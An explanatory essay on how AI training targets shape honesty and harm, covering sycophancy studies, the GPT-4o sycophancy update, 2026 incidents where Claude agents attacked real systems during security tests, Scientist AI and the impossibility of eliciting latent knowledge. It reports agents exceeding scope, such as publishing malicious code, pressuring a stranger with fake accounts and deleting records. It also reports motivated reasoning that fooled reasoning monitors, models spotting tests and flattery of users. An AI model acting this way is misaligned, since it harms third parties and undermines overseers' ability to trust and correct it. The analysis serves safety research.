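The simplest experiments change a model's instructions without training it, so they cannot erase anything it has learned. When Ibrahim and colleagues told untuned models to be warm, errors rose by as much as 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs, although the effect was less consistent than with training. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to be warm at all times cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm only about emotional matters produced the best trivia score of the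 eight instructions they tried. Their scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their friendly wording.

However, the blanket instruction to be warm raised Llama's score on math problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it reason step by step. A low score under ordinary instructions therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

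Another approach is to find out what a model believes in one setting and then put pressure on it in another. A test called MASK does this, and counts the model as dishonest if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it gave before. Shi and colleagues ran MASK on models trained to be warm with their smaller dataset. The table gives scores before and after training:

| Model | Trivia | Common falsehoods | Honesty on MASK |
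|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% → 66% | 74% → 74% | 50% → 27% |
| Qwen | 54% → 51% | 82% → 80% | 31% → 22% |
| DeepSeek | 49% → 49% | 73% → 73% | 68% → 55% |

Llama's factual scores did not change, but its honesty score fell by almost half. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training for warmth can make a model less honest without reducing its knowledge. The honesty test, a version of MASK, has only 125 questions, so Qwen's smaller drop could be due to chance.

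Knowledge and honesty can also move in opposite directions. After warm training on the larger set of conversations, Qwen's trivia score fell from 54% to 45%, while its honesty score rose from 31% to 65%. Adding emotional phrases to users' questions made both the Llama and DeepSeek models more honest on MASK, with or without fine-tuning, but usually made their medical reasoning worse. The original Llama sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by recommending crisis support instead of answering. It did better on the same questions without the emotional phrases, so it still had the medical knowledge.

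The experiments with user ratings are further evidence that models can have correct information that they do not give users. The therapy chatbot that encouraged susceptible users still gave sound advice to everyone else. The booking assistant had received an error message when it reported success. *Moloch's Bargain* is harder to interpret. The models had the correct product descriptions and death tolls in their input, but El and Zou did not ask them afterward whether their claims were true. The trained models may have learned to write vivid details without checking them, rather than to conceal what they could identify as true.

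Training may also distort reasoning in a way that fits neither description. Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy model write private notes before it replied. The notes almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The justification may have been an excuse for a reply that training had already made likely, or the model may have come to treat it as true. We can't tell which from the notes, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Another problem is that training can change the reasoning without changing the behavior, as it did in Google's accident.

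A model's stated confidence can be a poor measure of how reliable its answers are. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right about 37% of the time but gave an average confidence near 50%. As the researchers made its choice of words more random, agreement among its repeated answers to the same question fell from 66% to 30%, but its stated confidence hardly changed over most of that range.

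A developer can instead look for the missing information in a network's internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi networks. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model tuned for warmth by looking for the correct answer in its internal activity while it gives a wrong one, then strengthening that signal to see whether the reply improves. None of the experiments on warmth, sales or user ratings did this, so they don't show how much of the rise in errors on plain questions comes from lost knowledge.

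## What deployed systems have shown

When a deployed system harms someone, investigators can rarely retrain it with a different target to see what would have happened, as researchers can in an experiment. They may be able to show that the harm occurred, but the evidence that the system's target caused it is much stronger in some cases than in others.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems buy prediction algorithms to find patients with complex needs, so that staff can give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one that affected millions of patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they were, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access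 to care.

Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care in a year. One receives all of it, but the other lives far from a clinic and receives only $7,000 worth. If a program gives extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, an algorithm that forecasts both costs perfectly will select the first patient and pass over the second. A patient who receives only 70% of the care they need would have to need more than about $11,400 worth to qualify. Patients with poor access are therefore sicker than others with the same score.

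Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same disparity. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

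Most of the gap disappeared when the target changed, so the evidence about the cause is unusually strong. The evidence about the size of the harm is weaker, because the study measured who qualified for help but not what happened to the patients who missed out.

The algorithm predicted cost well and would have suited an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients. A better forecast of cost would have preserved the gap, since the difference in spending was real. The failure came from using cost as a measure of health, not from sacrificing accuracy for usefulness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient proxies of this sort cause bias in many other settings.

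### What Twitter users clicked and what they wanted

Twitter was a real case of the kind of content website used as an example in the theorem about incomplete scores. Its ranking algorithm favored posts that each user was likely to engage with, for instance by liking or replying. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared this ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). They collected the first ten posts from each version of a participant's feed and asked the participant about them.

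The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Participants said such posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them, so the ranking did poorly at showing these users what they said they wanted.

The audit also lists the accounts that gained and lost the most. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, while the next biggest gain was 144. Other accounts that gained included partisan commentators from both left and right, and accounts that post animal videos and jokes. Most of the accounts that lost the most were news organizations, led by Reuters with 518 fewer appearances and *The New York Times* with 394 fewer.

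These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they may seem, and weaker than the participants' own answers. News organizations post constantly, which gives them many places in a chronological feed, so almost any other ranking would show them less. Musk owned the company, and his lead is so large that it may reflect special treatment as well as engagement.

The researchers compared two feeds for the same people at the same time, so they could attribute the difference in posts to the ranking with some confidence. They could not show that months of ranked feeds made users more hostile, because they asked only about reactions to particular posts. People may also say they dislike posts they enjoy.

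Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see their own side's views. Users' stated preferences are also a proxy, and they don't reflect how a society benefits when citizens hear from people they disagree with. Better predictions of engagement would not have solved either problem.

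### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot began to praise almost any idea, and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it trains model updates. The model writes several replies, and training makes the ones that score better on a combination of reward signals more likely. These signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

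OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had looked beneficial one at a time, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
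|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Flattery is the higher-scoring strategy only when the weight on user ratings exceeds one third. A developer who raised the weight in small steps might see nothing wrong until the step that crossed that threshold.

The update passed OpenAI's tests before release. It did well on standard questions in subjects such as math and coding, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on deliberate misuse, and no test that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

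The trial with users was a poor check on the new training signal because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the ratings, but the testers judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which Willison (2025) quotes, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

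The update clearly made the model more sycophantic, but it is less clear how much the new signal from user ratings contributed. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and given it more recent data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. The laboratory studies of sycophancy make the explanation plausible, because models in some of them became harmful when researchers trained them on similar ratings.

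### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even if developers respond to these cases by aiming for accurate predictions instead of approval or engagement, an accurate model can still do harm once people act on it, as in van Amsterdam and colleagues' example of the cancer center that rations radiotherapy.

Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones, and at first treats them all with radiotherapy. After six months, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. The center's model learns these rates, so the center stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors. Radiotherapy had made no difference to patients with slow-growing tumors, and 60 of them still survive. But it had been helping the others, and now only 20 of them survive.

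With only two groups, the AUROC (the measure of how well a model ranks patients) is the average of two shares. One is the share of survivors who were in the group with better predictions, and the other is the share of deaths that were in the group with worse predictions:

before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

The model looks better after the change, although 20 more patients have died. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the new policy was working.

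The reverse can also happen. Suppose that a model identifies 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, none of whom receives treatment. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The table compares this with the radiotherapy example:

| Change in treatment | AUROC before | AUROC after | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
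| Doctors give a drug to people at high risk of a heart attack | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

The heart model gets worse at ranking patients because doctors have used it to protect the people most at risk. A hospital that withdrew it for declining accuracy would give up a successful policy.

Checking calibration would reveal a change in both examples, since the model gives one group a 40% chance of the outcome and only 20% now have it. The drop is bad if the outcome is survival and good if it is a heart attack. To interpret it, the hospital needs to know what happened to patients and how their treatment changed.

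Retraining on the latest records could make things worse. A retrained heart model would correctly learn that people in the high-risk group now have a 20% risk. If doctors prescribe the drug only above 30%, they would stop prescribing it, and the risk would return to 40%. The continuous learning Bakin recommends would have this problem unless the system also learned the drug's effect.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects and found that harmful policies with improving accuracy do not require extreme conditions. Such policies appeared at ordinary treatment effects, even when the two groups responded similarly to treatment, and the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1. Doctors also use predictions as the example describes. In small-cell lung cancer, they have scores intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

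This is evidence that the harm is plausible, but it does not document a hospital where it happened. The most convincing test would be a trial that randomly gave the model to some caregivers and not others, then compared their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would also detect a problem like the one with the health-cost algorithm. If one group of patients has always had worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and doctors who withhold treatment because of those predictions will perpetuate the difference.

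Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that future models predict what would happen to a patient under each treatment, which is still a form of accuracy.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems during security tests. The agents were not in ordinary use, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, but the attacks affected real people. The agents often stated that their targets were simulated. If they attacked because they believed this, a more accurate picture of their situation would have prevented the attacks.

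Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model was doing an exercise that required it to find information hidden on a fictional organization's computers. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious program in a public software library, and fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic thinks all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model used a login that leaked from one of these computers to enter that company's database.

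Another incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body whose testers had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

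In July, Anthropic initially said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the British researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. By September, Anthropic said that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the model's stated beliefs.

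### Whether a false picture caused the attacks

Both organizations replayed parts of the incidents in safe simulations and changed the information available to the model. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan. When the researchers added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model's output described it as real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan about as often as before.

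In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) edited Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the test. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16.

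| Researchers | What they added | Runs in which Mythos 5 carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing | about 45% |
| Anthropic | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Anthropic | A plain statement that the system was real | 0% |
| UK AISI | 16 pieces of information that the target was real and uninvolved | 100% |
| UK AISI | The same 16, plus an instruction not to attack | 12% |

The two organizations replayed different incidents and counted different actions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as carrying on. Anthropic's figure was zero, but in 22% of those runs the model instead looked for a simulated place to publish its program.

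Position may partly explain why one plain statement stopped the model in Anthropic's test while 16 pieces of information had no effect in the British one. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest result the model had received, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues placed theirs in a long summary of past work. In a separate test, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

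Mythos 5 could often state that a real person would be harmed, and it attacked anyway. In the British replay, telling it what not to do had much more effect than telling it what was true. These results count against the explanation that it attacked simply because it lacked accurate information. However, the plain statement in Anthropic's test redirected the model, so what it took to be real made some difference.

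The model also handled evidence in a lopsided way. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. It therefore had the information it needed for an accurate picture and could interpret it, but rarely did so during the task.

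Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of bad argument in models' answers about whether the target was real, and all favored concluding that it was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that a responsible test would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the test. This assumes that the testers wanted the attack. Mythos 5 also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulated future, although Anthropic had released the model that year. It used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

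The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that leans toward whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They suggest that training may have favored models that reach conclusions useful for finishing tasks, whether or not the evidence supports them. If so, this would be an example of how tuning for task success can be dangerous, because it would have produced a false picture of the world that helped the models finish tasks.

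But the evidence for that origin is indirect. Järviniemi and colleagues did not have detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but these examples did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. It also found that adding more training on good conduct reduced the bias.

It is also unclear what the model took to be true at the time. Anthropic examined the network's internal activity and found a signal that the surroundings were real in 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called them simulated. The tool's readings can include made-up content, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The model's own answers are not reliable either. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described their question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

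In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 did damage even though it correctly recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name, so it was wrong about what it had permission to do. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

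An agent's false picture of the world can also mislead the people or programs that supervise it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for reckless behavior. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that could block the agent's actions as it worked caught the behavior reliably.

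Later models did better in a wider test by UK AISI, which used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The improvement may be partly illusory, because newer Claude models suspected much more often that researchers were testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might not behave well elsewhere, so in this case a more accurate world model makes the evidence of safety harder to trust.

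The instructions also mattered because they gave the agents no approved way to give up. In one incident, an internal Anthropic research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it on the internet and broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic replayed the incident and told the model it could end the exercise without penalty if something had gone wrong. When the model got this option soon after the target disappeared, it stopped in every run. When it got the option later, while already debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten steps in only 40% of runs.

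## Design proposals and legal rules that choose between the two targets

One proposed remedy for failures like Mythos 5's is to separate prediction from action. A system with no task of its own forecasts harm, and its forecast can be used to stop an agent that does have a task. Other researchers would limit what a system knows, because some harms are possible only with certain knowledge. European lawmakers based their rules on the task a system is sold for, then added requirements about accuracy and harm.

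### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. This is nearly the reverse of Bakin's proposal, because Scientist AI learns to explain a fixed body of data and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Scientist AI should be very intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

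The system has two parts. The first, which they call the world model, writes theories about what causes what. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Ten extra bits therefore make a theory about a thousand times less credible, unless it fits the data better. The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates an answer's probability by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

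Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well. One gives a 20% chance that a new pesticide will poison a river, and the other gives no chance. Ordinary training could settle on either theory. Averaging them gives a 10% chance, so a rule against risks above 5% would block the pesticide. If the first theory took three more bits to state, it would have only a ninth of the total weight. The average would fall to 2.2%, and the same rule would allow the pesticide. Averaging prevents overconfidence, but it makes the result depend on how the system measures simplicity.

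Scientist AI also has to separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". It treats a text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and the claim's truth as one possible reason they made it. This is meant to stop the system from repeating what people say or telling them what they want to hear.

When used to check another system, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that probability was too high. If the agent argued that its surroundings were simulated, as Mythos 5 did, Scientist AI should record this as something the agent claimed. But Bengio and colleagues say the checker must be at least as capable as the agent, and people still have to name the harms it looks for. A harm that nobody named can get through, as it can with an impact penalty.

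### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. They warn that a system aiming for long-term accuracy might achieve it by making the world more predictable.

Publishing a forecast can also make it true. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if a trusted system forecasts 90%, because depositors rush to withdraw their money, but only a 5% chance if the system forecasts 5%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

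A 2025 proposal was to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its forecast. This prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling answers, but the answer may become wrong as soon as depositors read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the system can predict. If several forecasts would make themselves true, ordinary code chooses among them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. For the bank, that rule would pick the 5% forecast. The method brings back a preference about outcomes, but puts it in code that people can inspect. It also addresses the problem at the cancer center that rationed radiotherapy.

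Someone could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the results back. A more accurate predictor would make a more capable agent. A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that Bengio and his colleagues have not thought through what would happen if they succeeded, and that they will run into the same alignment failures that occur with agents. Bengio and his colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for danger, but they say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

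Competition is a further obstacle. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve this. Using Scientist AI as a check avoids part of the problem because companies could keep their agents, but they would have to pay for a second system at least as capable. Bengio and colleagues also concede that researchers had tried the paper's methods for generating theories only on small, specialized problems. Programs that plan with a model had generally done worse when they had to learn the model than when they were given it.

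### The case for safety in 2026

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In July, LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* as a formal argument for this claim.

The argument depends on a training rule that lets developers penalize the predictor for misjudging the chance of a blackout, but not for giving an answer that leads to one. The rule also bars them from choosing between two versions by comparing what happened after each was released. Bengio and colleagues argue that without feedback about consequences, training does not directly select for a predictor that steers events.

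Their main theorem sorts all possible predictors by how far their probabilities are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof is short because it assumes a limit on this multiplier, C. Nobody can calculate the share or the limit in practice, so the argument depends on reasons for thinking that both are small.

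The main reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose Scientist AI screens a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments about each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and if 1% of predictors held it, 1% would make them all. Mythos 5's bad arguments were similarly coordinated, since they all favored the same conclusion, though LawZero's method would exclude the kind of training that may have caused them.

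Researchers could test the theory by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary for the public, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only the risk that a predictor develops hidden goals, and not misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor. The theorem also measures danger by what the available data imply, so it offers no protection against hazards the data do not reveal.

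Much of the system also remained to be built. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but provides no finished algorithm for it. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### True answers and honest ones

Even a system with an excellent world model may not report what the model contains. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how developers could train a system to report its beliefs about things they cannot observe themselves. They distinguish two standards:

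- An answer is true if it matches the facts.
- An answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

Suppose a system infers from measurements of temperature, rain and wind that there is a 70% chance the sun shone. If someone asks whether the sun shone, the system's honest answer is "yes", even if the day was cloudy and the true answer is "no".

Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide when a system is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guess is then always right. This suggests that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers. But they can reward only answers that someone has judged to be true.

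In another of their examples, a system learns to report whether computer code is correct, and an engineer grades its answers. If the engineer grades every training example correctly, a system that reports its own belief gets full marks, but so does one that predicts the engineer's verdict. They differ only later, when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system reports the bug, while the other reports that the code is fine.

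The impossibility theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and that the training method does not favor any one system over others that behave equally well in training. The method may then produce a system that imitates the grader, so it cannot guarantee an honest one.

The outcome is worse if the grader makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always misses one kind of bug, which affects 20 of 1,000 training examples. The honest system then scores 98% and the imitator 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every system that performs optimally is an imitator.

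The first result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some systems than others that score equally well, and they might favor the honest one. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal activity, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi networks. In other respects, it makes the problem easier for developers by assuming that they and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A real system might have no concept that corresponds to the question, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

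Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. No grader scores its answers, but people wrote much of its data, so it too could learn to predict what people would say. LawZero's design relies on a preference for simple explanations. When many unconnected people report the same thing, supposing that it is true is usually simpler than explaining each report separately. Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat this as an assumption that needs testing. It seems weakest when many people share the same mistake.

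The design also requires the system to state its reasons in ordinary language and penalizes reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

A system could also behave differently in training and in use if it could tell the two apart. In experiments by LawZero, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters easily detected disturbances to their internal activity. With examples, the models could also learn to distinguish a kind of disturbance that developers have used in training from a kind that developers sometimes add during use.

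### Narrow systems and withheld knowledge

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a different route to safety, called comprehensive AI services. Developers would build many systems that each do a limited job, including developing new services, instead of one general agent. Together, these systems could match a general agent's abilities. Translation, for instance, may require extensive knowledge of language, but it doesn't require planning anything beyond the passage being translated.

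Bengio and colleagues (2025) also think narrow agents may be safe enough to operate, as long as developers restrict both the agents' knowledge and their actions. But they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

Drexler's approach is harder to apply when a job spans several services. Organizing a move to another country, for example, involves contracts, travel, schools and money. Whatever coordinates those services has to handle varied goals with many steps, so by the theorem on general agents it will need a broad world model. Bengio and colleagues also observed in 2025 that the leading companies were concentrating on general agents.

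In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggest withholding knowledge of people from an AI system. They imagine asking an advanced system to design a city's transit network. If the system knows nothing about human judgment and people like the design, their approval is good evidence that the design works. But a system with a model of what people approve of may have produced a plan that merely looks good. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update had a similar weakness.

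Kumar and Garrabrant recognize that it is difficult to keep a system ignorant of people, since most data about the world contain information about them. Such ignorance would also have drawbacks, because an AI designing a transit system without a model of people could not predict where crowds would form or which residents a night train would keep awake. Those residents may not be passengers, so their lost sleep could easily be a harm outside the AI's task.

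Filtering training data is a more limited version of the idea. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing text about potentially dangerous biology before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after ordinary training.

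This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain, because their developers cannot monitor how people use them. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for example from a web search, so the protection depends partly on what information the system can access.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed like an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering tokens also did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. Their choice of subject illustrates a potential drawback, since a real assistant that knew so little medicine would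 be useless to many people who needed medical help.

A partial world model is a safeguard against harms that require the missing knowledge, such as making a weapon. It would not stop the delivery robot from splashing people, because the robot needs to know more about its surroundings to avoid doing so.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, ties its accuracy requirement to the task. Among the uses it permits, it regulates "high-risk" ones most strictly, such as hiring, access to credit and some medical devices. The provider of such a system defines its "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use. The system must be accurate enough for that purpose, and the instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

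This alone would not have exposed the problem with the health-cost algorithm, which predicted cost very well, but the Act's separate rules on risk might have. Under those rules a high task score is not enough, because providers must also identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks to people other than users. They must consider the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside that purpose that they could expect from ordinary human behavior or from interaction with other systems.

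The Act also covers systems that keep learning after release, as Bakin recommends. Providers must prevent biased outputs from distorting the data a system later learns from, or reduce this distortion as far as possible. The retrained heart-attack model is a harder case, because its new data were accurate rather than biased.

The Act is weak here because the provider defines the purpose and decides which risks are foreseeable. For most high-risk systems that are not part of another regulated product, the provider also checks its own compliance. A company that has not thought about people outside its customer base may leave them out of both the score and the risk assessment. The Act also does not fully cover the cyclist example, because the detailed requirements for cars come mainly from separate vehicle laws.

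General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the Act gives them separate rules. Providers must document how the models work, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The rules take effect in stages. Bans on certain practices, including some forms of harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2, 2025, and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Under the original law, the rules for most high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively.

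### Simulated worlds as testing grounds

Developers increasingly train and test robots and vehicles in simulations, some of which are themselves learned from data. A mistake in the simulation can spread to everything that depends on it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that existing rules do not fully address this problem. Rules about content cover what a system produces, and rules about agents cover what it may do. The brief adds a third concern, whether a learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use.

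Its main example is a simulation that understates how often cars skid in the rain. Suppose that driving at a certain speed leads to a skid on 5% of wet trips in reality but only 1% in the simulation. A car trained in the simulation may choose that speed because the risk looks acceptable. If the developers then test the car in the same simulation, they will see it skid on 1% of wet trips, a fifth of the rate on real roads.

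Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is good enough to justify approving such a simulation for safety-critical use. Some benchmarks measure whether generated video looks smooth and realistic, which is weak evidence that its physics is correct. Newer ones test physical understanding, but a model can score well on them and still have serious weaknesses. Their brief recommends public funding for better measurement, continued field testing until it exists, and independent evaluators who choose the test conditions themselves. Without such evaluators, a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the vendor's own simulator.

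The brief discloses that its co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, which builds world models. The brief's call for publicly funded data and simulation could benefit the industry, though its testing requirements would raise the industry's costs.

The brief recommends that safeguards depend on how people use a system rather than on what type of model it is. Errors that are tolerable in a renderer that produces images for an architect would be dangerous in a simulator used to plan a bridge. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns this into a framework for contracts, purchasing and audits. Deployers would have to show that a system's learned environment is valid for the intended use before relying on it, and keep records that connect what the system perceived with what it did.

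This leaves open what the intended use includes. A simulation could perfectly reproduce how tires grip wet asphalt but contain no cyclists. It would be valid for testing braking distances, but a self-driving car trained in it would have had no practice leaving a cyclist enough room.
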